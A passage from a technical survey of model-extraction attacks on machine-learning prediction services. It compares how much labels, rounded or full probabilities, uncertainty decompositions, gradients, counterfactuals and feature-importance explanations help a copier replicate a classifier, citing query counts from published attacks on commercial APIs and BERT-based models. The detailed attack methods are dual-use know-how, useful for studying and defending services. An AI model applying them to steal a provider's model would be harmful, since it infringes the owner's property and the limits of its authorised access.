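where B is the variation in expected loss between inputs and W is the average noise at a single input. Exact probabilities remove W and leave B / N. Menon and colleagues prove that the variance never rises as a result, and that it stays the same if every answer is certain anyway or if the student's loss does not depend on the answer.

The same formula applies to a simpler task, estimating the average probability across a family of compounds. Suppose half of them have a probability of 0.6 and half 0.8. Then B is 0.01 and W is 0.20, so exact probabilities reduce the number of queries by a factor of 21. If instead half have a probability of 0.05 and half 0.95, B is about 0.20 and W about 0.05, and the factor is only 1.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from which compounds the copier happened to pick.

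The formula also shows how to allocate a limited number of calls. With 5,000 calls for the second family, asking once about each of 5,000 compounds gives about a quarter of the variance of asking five times about each of 1,000. Repeating questions makes sense only when the copier has run out of new inputs, so stated probabilities are most valuable to someone with little data.

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible error rates for three kinds of answer, given S possible inputs, A possible outcomes and n queries on randomly drawn inputs. The error is the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the copy's probabilities and the original's. For 1,000 compounds and the question of which of six solvents works best, the rates give the following numbers of queries,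 ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the service returns | Error rate | Queries for an error of 0.1 | Queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sampled answer | √(SA / n) | 600,000 | 60,000,000 |
| A sampled answer and its probability | SA / n | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Full probabilities | S / n | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Full probabilities save a factor of 60 at the looser target and 600 at the stricter one. A copier who needs only a rough model therefore gains much less from them than one who wants the probabilities right to two decimals. Zhao and Zhu also show that sampled answers alone can approach the faster 1 / n rate when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer for every input.

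These are worst-case rates. With full probabilities, the only remaining error comes from inputs that the random draws missed, so a copier who could choose the compounds would need only 1,000 calls. The analysis also treats every compound as unrelated to the others, so an answer about ethanol would reveal nothing about methanol. Real student models generalise from one to the other, so they need less coverage and less repetition.

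*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) analyses a student that does generalise. Both teacher and student are linear classifiers with d inputs, and the teacher returns exact probabilities. With d or more queries, the student recovers the teacher exactly, as in the equation-solving example. With fewer, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the span of the queried inputs. If one input counts fluorine atoms and none of the queried compounds contains fluorine, the student's weight on that input stays at zero, however precise the probabilities are.

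A partial copy can still agree with the teacher on most inputs. Let q(θ) be the share of inputs whose direction differs from that of the teacher's weights by an angle of at least θ, ignoring sign. Phuong and Lampert prove that, with n < d queries, the expected rate of disagreement is at most

q(β) + q(90° − β)^n

for any angle β up to 90 degrees. The first term covers test inputs that lie close to the decision boundary, and the second is the chance that none of the n queries pointed close enough to the weights to be useful. If a wide enough gap separates the two classes, the first term is zero and the bound shrinks exponentially. With q(90° − β) = 0.9, for example, 30 queries give an expected fidelity of at least 96 per cent, even for a model with 1,000 inputs. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, extended this bound to very wide networks. In their experiments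 disagreement fell as a power of the number of samples, and it fell faster with probabilities than with labels.

In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained a student language model with 300 million parameters on the outputs of a teacher ten times as large. At each position in the text, they drew next tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities, getting about 12 distinct tokens on average. The student reached a loss of 2.75, the same as a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, compared with 2.81 for training on the text without a teacher. So few draws cannot determine the distribution at any one position, but the student generalises across billions of positions, and the independent sampling errors largely cancel. A copier with many inputs therefore needs fewer draws for each one than the 2,100 calculated earlier.

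The advantage also shrinks with long training. After ten times as much text, all three students in that experiment had the same loss, 2.48, though the distilled ones still agreed with the teacher slightly more often. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, explain why this happens in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Students trained on real labels and students trained on an ideal teacher's predictions converge to the same parameters, but the second group's estimates are less noisy. The difference is proportional to the variance of the labels and is negligible when labels are almost certain. By this account, probabilities reduce the amount of training data a student needs but don't raise the quality it can eventually reach.

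### How inaccurate probabilities mislead a student

Random noise averages out over many queries, but systematic errors do not. Returning only the top K tokens introduces a systematic error. When Anshumann and colleagues gave the student only the 12 likeliest tokens with their exact probabilities, its loss was 2.87, worse than with no teacher. The student had learned to give the missing tokens a probability of zero and to scale up the rest. If the visible tokens have a total probability of 0.8, one with a probability of 0.40 ends up at 0.50.

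A copier can partly repair this by changing how it trains, even if the API returns the same output. With the top 50 tokens, ordinary training closed 5 per cent of the gap between training with no teacher and training with full probabilities. Adding a single "ghost" token to hold the remaining probability raised that to 59 per cent. Zhao and Zhu found that the training method also matters when a service returns a sampled answer with its probability. A student that uses the probability as a weight in the usual training loss converges to the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, so that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A different loss function avoids this problem.

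If the teacher's own probabilities are wrong, better training on them does not help a copier who wants an accurate model. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between the loss that the student minimises and its true average loss by

V / N + c · (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²,

where V is the variance of the loss across inputs and c is a constant. More queries shrink the first term but not the second. Converting the second into laboratory work makes its size clearer. If a compound's true probability of dissolving is 0.3 and the service returns 0.4, the squared error is 0.01, which matches the average of 21 independent yes-or-no measurements. If the service returns 0.6, its answer is worth only two or three.

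Menon and colleagues tested how the quality of a teacher's probabilities affects its students, using artificial teachers that all gave the same labels but distorted the probabilities by different amounts. The most overconfident teacher turned 0.70 into about 0.95, and the least confident turned it into almost exactly 0.50. Students of the undistorted teacher were the most accurate. In a second experiment, the teachers were image classifiers of increasing depth. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities became worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

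Training a student model well requires probabilities that are right for each input, so calibration alone is not enough. The service that returns 0.40 for every compound would score badly on the second term.

*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) shows that when a student trains on sampled labels, each new example pushes it away from the correct probabilities even if it has already learned them, because the label is always 0 or 1. Training on exact probabilities removes these pushes. The benefit shrinks as the teacher's probabilities become noisier, and eventually disappears. Morad and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian teachers, which average over many plausible parameter settings and tend to be better calibrated. In their experiments, such teachers raised student accuracy by up to 4.27 per cent compared with ordinary ones. Scientist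 AI aims to average over theories in a similar way, so a successful version would probably be an unusually good teacher.

If the copier wants fidelity to the original model, the copy must also reproduce the original's miscalibration, so the second term in the bound no longer counts as an error.

### What a split of the uncertainty adds

Suppose two services each run two models. For one compound the first service's models give 0.2 and 0.4, and the second's give 0 and 0.6. Both services report an average of 0.3, with a total variance of 0.21, but the decompositions differ:

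- {0.2, 0.4}: 0.21 = 0.20 aleatoric + 0.01 epistemic
- {0, 0.6}: 0.21 = 0.12 aleatoric + 0.09 epistemic

With only two models, the copier can work out both answers from the split. The square root of the epistemic part is the distance of each answer from the average, so the first pair is 0.3 ± 0.1, or 0.2 and 0.4, and the second is 0.3 ± 0.3, or 0 and 0.6. With more models, the copier learns how far apart the answers are, but not each individual answer.

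A copier who wants accuracy can use the epistemic part to decide how far to trust each answer. Menon and colleagues note that a good teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. A 0.5 that reflects chance is a correct target for a student, but one that reflects ignorance may be far from the truth. Cui and Pei weight two sources by the inverse of their variances, which minimises the variance of the combined estimate if both are unbiased and independent. Suppose the copier also has a public model that gives this compound 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.03. If the epistemic part is a fair measure of each service's expected squared error, the first service gets a weight of 3/4 and the second gets 1/4, for combined estimates of 0.35 and 0.45. Weighting by total variance, which is 0.21 for both services, would have given them the same weight.

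The practical gain may be small. Cui and Pei applied the rule to the variance of a language model's sampled answers, a variance that mixes both kinds of uncertainty. With five answers per question, students trained with weighting and with plain averaging both scored 0.365 for similarity to the correct answers, though the weighted students reproduced the teacher's pattern of variability slightly better.

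The epistemic part can also guide the next query. A high value suggests that the service had little training data on similar compounds. Its answers for these compounds depend on how it happened to extrapolate, so a copier's public model is less likely to predict them, and further queries there should improve fidelity more. A laboratory measurement would also improve accuracy most in this region. Since the service reports the value only after a query, the copier has to estimate it for new compounds, for instance by training a small model on the values already returned.

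A copier without access to the decomposition can partly substitute for it by training several student models and finding where they disagree. Their disagreement shows which of the service's answers are hardest to predict, which makes it a more direct guide to fidelity than the decomposition. However, it does not show where the service itself lacks knowledge, so it cannot replace the epistemic part as a measure of trust.

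Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) point out in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* that ordinary distillation of an ensemble keeps the average prediction but loses the disagreement among its members. To preserve it, they train one network on each member's separate predictions. For each input, this network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, whose mean gives the prediction and whose spread gives the epistemic uncertainty. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) notes that this uncertainty is particularly useful for detecting anomalies, which a student trained only on averages could not do in the same way.

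A yes-or-no service would not have to release its members' predictions for a copier to attempt something similar. The Dirichlet distribution then has two parameters, which follow from the average and the epistemic variance. Their sum is

0.21 / (epistemic part) − 1,

or 20 for the first service and about 1.3 for the second. Splitting each sum in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7 gives parameters of 6 and 14 for the first, and 0.4 and 0.93 for the second. The copy would then reproduce both the probability and the split, although a smooth distribution cannot show that the second service's models gave exactly 0 and 0.6.

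### Bits that are new to the copier

An answer's length or precision limits how much a copier can learn from it. The amount the copier actually learns also depends on how much of the answer it could already predict. In information theory, this amount is the answer's conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given everything the copier already has.

A good starting model can reduce the total benefit of querying a service while making probabilities relatively more attractive than labels. A probability given to two decimals contains at most 6.7 bits, and a two-class label at most 1. If a copier already has a public model that nearly always comes within 0.05 of the service's probability, only 11 values are plausible, and the answer contains at most about 3.5 new bits. If that model also predicts the service's label correctly 95 per cent of the time, a label contains on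 average at most 0.29 new bits. The ratio between the two limits therefore rises from about 7 to about 12.

Some of these new bits are useful only for certain purposes. If the service returns 0.70 and the public model 0.68, the difference may come from accidents in the service's training. A copier who wants to reproduce the service's outputs needs that difference, but one who wants an accurate model of solubility may gain nothing from it. An explanation in words can contain hundreds of bits, but a copier who is a chemist already knows that hydroxyl groups form hydrogen bonds with ethanol, and learns mainly which of several familiar mechanisms the service named.

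Answers also become more predictable as the copier learns. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, studied a related question about people labelling images. They counted how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a learner can read off from n labels over k classes:

- hard labels, which name one class: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)
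- soft labels, which rate every class: kn(k + n − 2) / 2

They then divided by the total number of comparisons. With ten images in ten classes, soft labels settle 26 per cent of them and hard labels 5 per cent. With 100 images in 100 classes, soft labels settle 25 per cent and hard labels only 0.5 per cent. When there are many images per class, the two follow similar trends as the data grow. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that cheap hard labels are a reasonable choice for very large datasets.

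The count leaves out the geometry that lets a learner deduce some comparisons from others, so it is closer to a measure of total information than of new information. It still suggests that probabilities help most when a copier has few examples of each kind of case. This is common in science, where a new measurement can be expensive.

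## Experiments on classifiers that return labels, rounded scores or full probabilities

Researchers measure how much probabilities help model extraction by copying the same classifier several times and changing only how much detail its answers contain. The main experiments of this kind date from 2016 to 2020. Copying small models from labels took 20 to 100 times as many queries as copying them from probabilities. For deep networks, copies trained on labels alone were less accurate than copies trained on probabilities, by between 0.1 and about 18 percentage points.

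### Small models on commercial services

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models on Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, two cloud services that trained models on customers' data and returned the models' predictions in response to queries. The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts. Both services returned a confidence value with each label, Amazon to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places.

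Amazon's models were logistic regressions, so the researchers could solve for the parameters. A model that recognised handwritten digits had 64 inputs and ten classes, which makes 650 parameters, and they copied it with 650 queries at a cost of seven cents. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. That count includes the queries used to find out how Amazon sorted numerical inputs into ranges before they reached the model. The outputs of both copies matched those of the originals on every input tested.

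The researchers then repeated the exercise without confidence values, on models they ran themselves. For logistic regressions with two classes, equation solving had needed 41 queries on average, while bisection with labels needed about 2,050. Adaptive retraining trains a copy on the labels collected so far, queries the points about which that copy is least certain, and trains again. It reached more than 99 per cent fidelity with 827 queries, about 20 times as many as equation solving needed to make an exact copy from probabilities.

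The factor was larger for softmax regressions, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes. With probabilities, an attacker needed 260 queries on average to make a perfect copy, while with labels alone it took 26,000 to exceed 99.9 per cent fidelity. Even this factor of 100 may understate the advantage of probabilities, because each answer contains several of them. For a softmax model with five classes and 530 parameters, 265 queries, half the number of parameters, were enough to make a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs.

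Tramèr and colleagues also copied neural networks with 20 hidden units. Five queries per parameter gave more than 99.9 per cent fidelity with probabilities, while 100 queries per parameter gave 99.2 per cent with labels. For one of these networks, probabilities gave 98.7 per cent fidelity with one query per parameter and 99.9 per cent with two, so copying from probabilities probably took 50 to 100 times fewer queries than copying from labels at equal fidelity.

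Rounding the probabilities hindered the attack much less than returning only labels. When the researchers rounded the probabilities of softmax models to four or five decimals, the attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone.

### Confidence values as names for the leaves of a tree

A decision tree gives every input in the same leaf the same answer, so a copier has no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence value to tell the leaves apart. Suppose a tree predicts that a compound with a melting point of 50 °C will dissolve, with confidence 0.83217. The copier changes only the melting point, first to 0 °C and then to 100 °C, and gets "yes" with confidence 0.91045 and 0.77630. Because the three values differ, the queries must have reached three different leaves,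 and a binary search finds the thresholds between them, say at 40 °C and 60 °C. The copier does the same for every other input feature, then sends a query into each new leaf. If the service returned only labels, all three answers would be "yes" and this search would miss both thresholds.

The researchers used this method to copy a 26-leaf BigML tree for credit risk perfectly in 1,722 queries. The method works less well when leaves share a confidence value. A tree built from a survey of how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct outputs, and its copy had a fidelity of 92 per cent on test inputs.

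BigML also accepted queries with missing features. It answered from the point where the tree could go no further, and the response revealed which feature the tree needed next. By starting with an empty query and filling in one feature at a time, the researchers made a copy of the steak tree that matched the original on every test input, using 4,013 queries. For the largest tree, with 318 leaves, this method reduced the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. Accepting incomplete inputs may therefore give a copier a considerable advantage even if the provider coarsens the answers.

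Rounding protected trees better than it protected softmax models, because it gives more leaves the same value. For four of the six classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack. The attack on the other two did not weaken until the researchers rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a quantity, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf. The attack would work just as well with badly calibrated confidence values, as long as they differed from leaf to leaf. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone, so their experiments give no ratio for trees.

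### Deep networks copied with public photographs and text

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers without knowing their architecture or training data. They sent the classifiers photographs from public collections, recorded the probabilities returned, and trained a second network to reproduce them. The second network had already been trained on ImageNet, a public set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. One of the original classifiers sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object with 78.8 per cent accuracy, and a copy trained on the probabilities it returned for 60,000 random ImageNet photographs reached 75.4 per cent.

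They then trained copies on less detailed answers. Copies trained on probabilities rounded to two decimals were 99 per cent as accurate as copies trained on full probabilities. The figure was 96 per cent with only the five highest probabilities, 91 per cent with only the two highest, and 76 to 84 per cent with labels alone, whatever the query budget. For the copy with 75.4 per cent accuracy, this would mean losing about 1 percentage point with rounding, 3 with the five highest probabilities, 7 with the two highest, and 12 to 18 with labels alone.

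Returning only labels probably hurts the copy so much because many of the photographs were unrelated to the task. Only 42 per cent of the 256 categories are also ImageNet categories. When a photograph shows something outside the 256, the classifier labels it with the category it most resembles, and the copy is trained as if that match were certain. Returning just the top two probabilities corrects much of this error.

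Returning labels instead of probabilities hurt the copies far less in an experiment on text. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers built on BERT, a public language model that both the owner and the copier could start from. They made queries out of Wikipedia sentences, some with words replaced at random. One classifier judged whether a text was positive or negative, another judged whether one sentence followed from a second, and a third answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. With labels only, the copies' accuracy fell by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 points on the three tasks, respectively. Fidelity fell by 0.7 and 1.3 points on the first two tasks and rose by 0.5 on the third, where the copier made only 9,427 queries.

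Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries while returning full probabilities, so the difference in accuracy can be converted into a number of queries. On the sentence-pair task, copies trained on probabilities reached 75.9 per cent accuracy with half the usual number of queries and 77.8 per cent with the usual number. The label-only copy reached 77.1 per cent. By interpolation, a copier with probabilities would have needed a little over three-quarters of the queries to match it, and the yes-or-no task gives almost the same fraction. Probabilities saved about a quarter of the queries here, compared with 95 to 99 per cent in the small models.

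Jagielski and colleagues chose a larger target, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. The copier had the ImageNet photographs without their labels. The researchers measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five most likely. In six comparisons, the accuracy of copies trained on all 1,000 probabilities and copies trained on only the top five differed by at most 0.26 points, and the top-five copies were more accurate in four. Fidelity differed by at most 0.62 points, and each kind of copy scored higher in some comparisons.

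The experiment compared copies trained on the classifier's probabilities with a network trained on ImageNet's original labels, and the copies did better by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This is the benefit of querying the classifier for someone who already has labelled data. The experiment did not measure the difference between using the classifier's probabilities and using its labels, because it did not include copies trained on those labels alone.

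Unlabelled data improved the copies much more than detailed answers did. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method in which the student also predicts labels for images it has not queried and trains on them. With 250 queries to a classifier of small photographs, the copy reached 88.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.4 per cent for ordinary training. Ordinary training reached only 86.5 per cent with 4,000 queries, so the unlabelled images reduced the number of queries needed more than 16-fold. This test did not vary the type of answer. On the Instagram-trained classifier, when the larger student also learned from unqueried images, returning all 1,000 probabilities instead of the top five raised accuracy by 0.06 points and fidelity by 0.62 points.

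The same paper describes an attack that recovers the weights of a network with one hidden layer from logits with 64 bits of precision. With about 600,000 queries, it copied networks of 50,000 parameters that classify handwritten digits, and the copies matched the originals on all 10,000 test images. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the attack fails if the API returns only some of the probabilities or only the label.

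### Why the gap narrows

The table lists the main comparisons. Fidelity is measured on labels, and the figures marked "about" were calculated by applying the published ratios to the copy with 75.4 per cent accuracy.

| Model copied | Answer type | Queries | Quality of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes (Tramèr and colleagues, average) | Probability | 41 | 100% fidelity |
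| | Label | 827 | Over 99% fidelity |
| Softmax regression (Tramèr and colleagues, average) | Full probabilities | 260 | 100% fidelity |
| | Label | 26,000 | Over 99.9% fidelity |
| Network with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues, average) | Full probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% fidelity |
| | Label | 108,200 | 99.2% fidelity |
| Image classifier, 256 classes (Orekondy and colleagues) | Full probabilities | 60,000 | 75.4% accuracy |
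| | Two decimals | 60,000 | About 75% accuracy |
| | Top 5 | 60,000 | About 72% accuracy |
| | Label | 60,000 | About 57–63% accuracy |
| Instagram-trained classifier, larger student (Jagielski and colleagues) | Full probabilities | 1.3 million | 94.3% top-5 accuracy |
| | Top 5 | 1.3 million | 94.2% top-5 accuracy |
| BERT, positive or negative text (Krishna and colleagues) | Full probabilities | 67,349 | 91.4% accuracy, 94.9% fidelity |
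| | Label | 67,349 | 91.3% accuracy, 94.2% fidelity |
| BERT, sentence pairs (Krishna and colleagues) | Full probabilities | 392,702 | 77.8% accuracy, 82.2% fidelity |
| | Label | 392,702 | 77.1% accuracy, 80.9% fidelity |

If a model is small and its form is known, the copier can use exact probabilities to solve for its parameters. A deep network has far too many parameters to solve for with this many queries, so the copier has to rely on the student model to generalise from the examples, and extra decimal places do little to help with that.

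An attacker copying a deep network also starts with a pre-trained model that has most of the necessary abilities. BERT had already learned English and the image networks had learned general visual features, so training on the target's answers only had to adapt them to a task. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) notes that the Knockoff Nets attack performed well when the copy's architecture differed from the original's, provided both used pre-trained networks.

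Labels also lose little information on natural inputs, because a classifier is confident about most of them. In one example from Krishna and colleagues, the original model assigns 99.9 per cent probability to its answer for a sentence pair, so replacing that probability with a label changes the training target by 0.1 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the same effect in their label-only copies, which made fewer errors on realistic test data than on random inputs. The random inputs more often fell close to a decision boundary.

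Some of the disagreement between a deep network and its copy comes from chance in training, so more precise answers from the original would not remove it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same answers from a classifier of clothing images. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 per cent of test images when their random starting weights and data order differed from the original's, and on only 93.7 per cent when these were identical. The remaining differences came from tiny variations in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic.

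### Originals that are often unsure

A calibrated scientific predictor differs from all these targets. None of the experiments varied calibration while holding the level of detail in the answers fixed, so they don't show whether calibrated probabilities are more useful for extraction than uncalibrated ones. Later studies often assume that full probabilities are available. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) assumes an API that always returns them, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) trains its copies on them in its standard setting.

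Fidelity measured on labels is also too lenient for a predictor whose main output is a probability. If every compound in a family has a 0.70 chance of dissolving, a student trained on labels learns a probability close to 1 for all of them and still has 100 per cent fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues compared probabilities for the regressions they solved exactly, and found differences below one in ten million. The comparisons on deep networks used only the predicted classes, so a copy trained on labels could have scored almost as well as one trained on probabilities while returning much worse probabilities.

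Returning only labels would probably lose more information for solubility than it did for text. Most sentences are clearly positive or negative, but laboratory noise leaves many compounds with an intermediate probability even with the best possible model. The provider also has fewer ways to coarsen the answer to a yes-or-no question. The top answer's score reveals the full distribution, so the provider can only round the score or remove it. Rounding to two decimals hardly affected the copies of the image classifier, so it would offer little protection against approximate copying.

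A copier may also have less suitable inputs. Orekondy and colleagues attacked one medical classifier, which graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina with 58.1 per cent accuracy. Their copy, trained on random ImageNet photographs, reached 47.7 per cent, even though they received full probabilities. The loss was larger than for any of the other three classifiers they attacked, which recognised birds, rooms and everyday objects.

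One experiment comes close to testing an uncertainty decomposition. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of a question-answering model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The versions' answers overlapped by 90 per cent on F1, a measure of shared words, for real questions and by 53 per cent for questions assembled from random words in Wikipedia passages. Disagreement between the versions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. Copies trained on queries where the five versions agreed were much better than copies trained on queries where they disagreed, especially when the copier had few queries. A service that returned its epistemic uncertainty would give a copier much the same information.

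## Experiments that add explanations to predictions

Nearly every published experiment finds that explanations help an attacker copy a model, but few show by how much. Oksuz and colleagues review 13 extraction studies and find that many do not compare attacks that differ only in whether they use the explanation.

Milli and colleagues isolated the effect of gradients by training copies on the same queries with and without them. Two other studies in the review come close to isolating the effect of explanations. One trained the same kind of student model on predictions alone and on predictions plus explanations. The other, MEGEX, compared its attack with a rebuilt version of an older one, using closely matched networks and training. The best-known experiments on counterfactuals and on feature importance do not isolate the effect of explanations.

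### Gradients for a copier with no data

The attack in *MEGEX* (2021) is meant for a copier who has no photographs to send to an image classifier. The copier trains a second network, called a generator, to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree as much as possible. The service labels those images, and the copy trains on the answers. To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement L would change if each pixel x changed slightly:

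∇L(x) = (∂ℓ/∂f̂) · ∇f̂(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f) · ∇f(x),

where f is the original, f̂ is the copy and ℓ is the formula that measures their disagreement. The copier can compute everything here except ∇f(x), the gradient of the original.

A raw gradient explanation gives the copier that gradient exactly. Without one, the copier has to estimate it by altering the image slightly, querying again and measuring how much the probabilities change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so measuring the effect of each one would take 3,072 extra queries per image. The older attack, by Truong and colleagues, uses far fewer queries to make a rough estimate.

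Oksuz and colleagues report that in the 2024 version of the study, the copy reached 81.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries with explanations, while the older attack needed 20 million. With explanations, 20 million queries gave 91.61 per cent. Most of the saving comes from the more precise gradient. In the 2021 version of *MEGEX*, the explanation removed only one query in seven from each round of training, but the generator learned much more from an exact gradient than from a rough estimate.

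Even the smaller query budget is very large. Jagielski and colleagues used unlabelled images to make a more accurate copy of a classifier of small photographs with only 250 queries, so having suitable inputs can save far more queries than receiving gradients. Each explanation in the gradient-based attack is also long, because it contains a gradient for each of the ten classes, or 30,720 numbers in total.

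Providers often return processed gradients instead of raw ones. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a second paper titled *MEGEX*, tested two common methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which Milli and colleagues also tried, averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

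Raw gradients clearly improved the final copy only on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three tasks, where they were the only explanations that helped. Smoothed gradients produced a copy with about 60 per cent accuracy when the service averaged 25 of them and about 40 per cent when it averaged 10, and integrated gradients did about as badly. The older attack, which uses no explanations, produced a better copy than either. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, smoothed gradients, raw gradients and the older attack worked equally well. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, every method worked, even one that never trained its generator.

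A copier can in principle recover raw gradients from integrated gradients by comparing the explanations of two nearly identical images. Miura and colleagues tried this, and they attribute its failure on two of the datasets to inaccurate recovery, which they had already seen in deep networks. However, their published formula gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, not the gradient itself, so a corrected attack might do better. Smoothing the gradients is not a reliable defense either. It had almost no effect on Milli and colleagues' attack, which used gradients as training targets for the copy rather than to steer a generator.

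### Counterfactuals and the position of the boundary

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied a small neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from census records in the public Adult dataset. For each query, the service returned a label and a counterfactual, and the copier trained a student on both the queried record and the counterfactual. Fidelity depended heavily on what the copier knew about the data.

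| What the copier knew | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same dataset | 89% | 94–95% |
| How common each value of each feature is | 86% | About 93% |
| Only the range of each feature | 82% | 84–86% |

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a student on labels alone, using 8,059 real records. It reached 81.3 per cent fidelity, less than training with 100 counterfactuals achieved. The comparison is weak, though, because the label-only student seems to have learned almost nothing. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted this would have roughly matched the student's 76.1 per cent accuracy. The label-only student on a second dataset, of credit card defaults, had the same problem. On a third dataset, about reoffending, the label-only student's fidelity rose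 from 71 to 85 per cent when the copier could choose among several network designs, while the fidelity of the copies trained with counterfactuals hardly changed. Better training on labels would probably have narrowed the gap considerably.

Counterfactuals may have helped partly by balancing the training data. Each input labeled "no" comes with a counterfactual labeled "yes", so the student cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. A copier who receives only labels could get some of this benefit by giving the rarer label more weight in training.

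In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained students of the same design, in the same way, on either labels alone or labels plus counterfactuals. Averaged over 100 runs on each of five datasets, the students trained with counterfactuals had higher fidelity, but their lead shrank as the number of queries grew. The label-only copiers chose their queries at random or spread them widely. None of them searched for the decision boundary, although bisection can locate it along a line with about 20 labels. The experiment therefore probably still overstates how much counterfactuals would help a skilled copier.

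In the same paper, Wang and colleagues point out that training on one counterfactual per query can misplace the student's boundary. Suppose the solubility service answers "yes" for compounds that melt below 120 °C and "no" otherwise. The copier asks about a compound that melts at 200 °C and gets "no", with a counterfactual at 118 °C. A student trained on these two points tends to put its boundary halfway between them, at 159 °C, and so misclassifies every compound from 120 to 159 °C. Wang and colleagues correct this by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which might be 122 °C, with the answer "no". The midpoint between 118 and 122 °C is 120 °C, the true boundary.

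DualCF gave the highest fidelity on all five datasets when queries were few. But it makes two explanation calls for each starting point, and the published curves seem to show fidelity by number of starting points, so part of its lead may come from the extra calls. It also requires a service that explains how to turn a "yes" into a "no", which a lender, for example, would have little reason to offer.

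For linear models, the second counterfactual also helps when a service returns points some way past the boundary. Otto and colleagues assume that the copier knows how far past it the points are. But if both counterfactuals overshoot by the same distance, their midpoint lies exactly on the boundary, so the copier does not need to know that distance. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy every label.

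They also raised the probability required of the service's counterfactuals from 0.6 to 0.9, and fidelity barely changed. They attribute this to neural networks becoming overconfident during training, so that a point with a probability of 0.9 can lie very close to the boundary. In a calibrated solubility model, the probability would probably rise more slowly if laboratory noise made many compounds uncertain, and a compound at 0.9 might be far from one at 0.5. The boundary of a student trained on single counterfactuals would then shift less, because the query and the counterfactual would lie at more similar distances from the service's boundary.

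### Feature importance as a guide and as a training target

Feature-importance explanations rank the input features by how much they contributed to a prediction. LIME alters the input many times, records the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP divides the prediction among the features according to how much each one changes it, on average, when added to different combinations of the others.

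*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used these rankings to choose queries. In one example, a model recommends a crop from soil and weather measurements. It predicts "orange" for a sample with a humidity of 91.71, and LIME lists humidity as an important feature with a local threshold of about 88.5. The copier then queries the same sample with the humidity lowered to 88.49, just across the threshold. The copier repeats this for the most important features of each sample, then trains a student on all the labels. SHAP doesn't provide thresholds, so the copier has to guess how far to move each feature. With the same number of starting samples, SHAP was less useful than LIME.

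The large reported reduction in queries comes from comparing two attacks that had different aims and were tested in separate papers. On a decision tree trained on the Adult data, AUTOLYCUS reached 93.7 per cent fidelity with 1,000 queries guided by SHAP, while Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack needed 18,323 queries for an exact copy. The only baseline in AUTOLYCUS was a copy trained without queries, on the few real samples the copier already had. Nobody ran the same search with features chosen at random, so the experiments do not show what the explanations contributed. On a dataset of mushrooms, copies guided by SHAP were little better than the baseline for most types of model.

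One comparison in the paper seems wrong. For a logistic regression that sorts irises into three species from four measurements, the paper lists 644 queries for equation solving and 100 for the new attack. This model has 15 parameters, so an attacker with exact probabilities could solve for them with at most 15 queries. An attack using only probabilities should therefore need fewer queries for this model than one using labels and LIME explanations.

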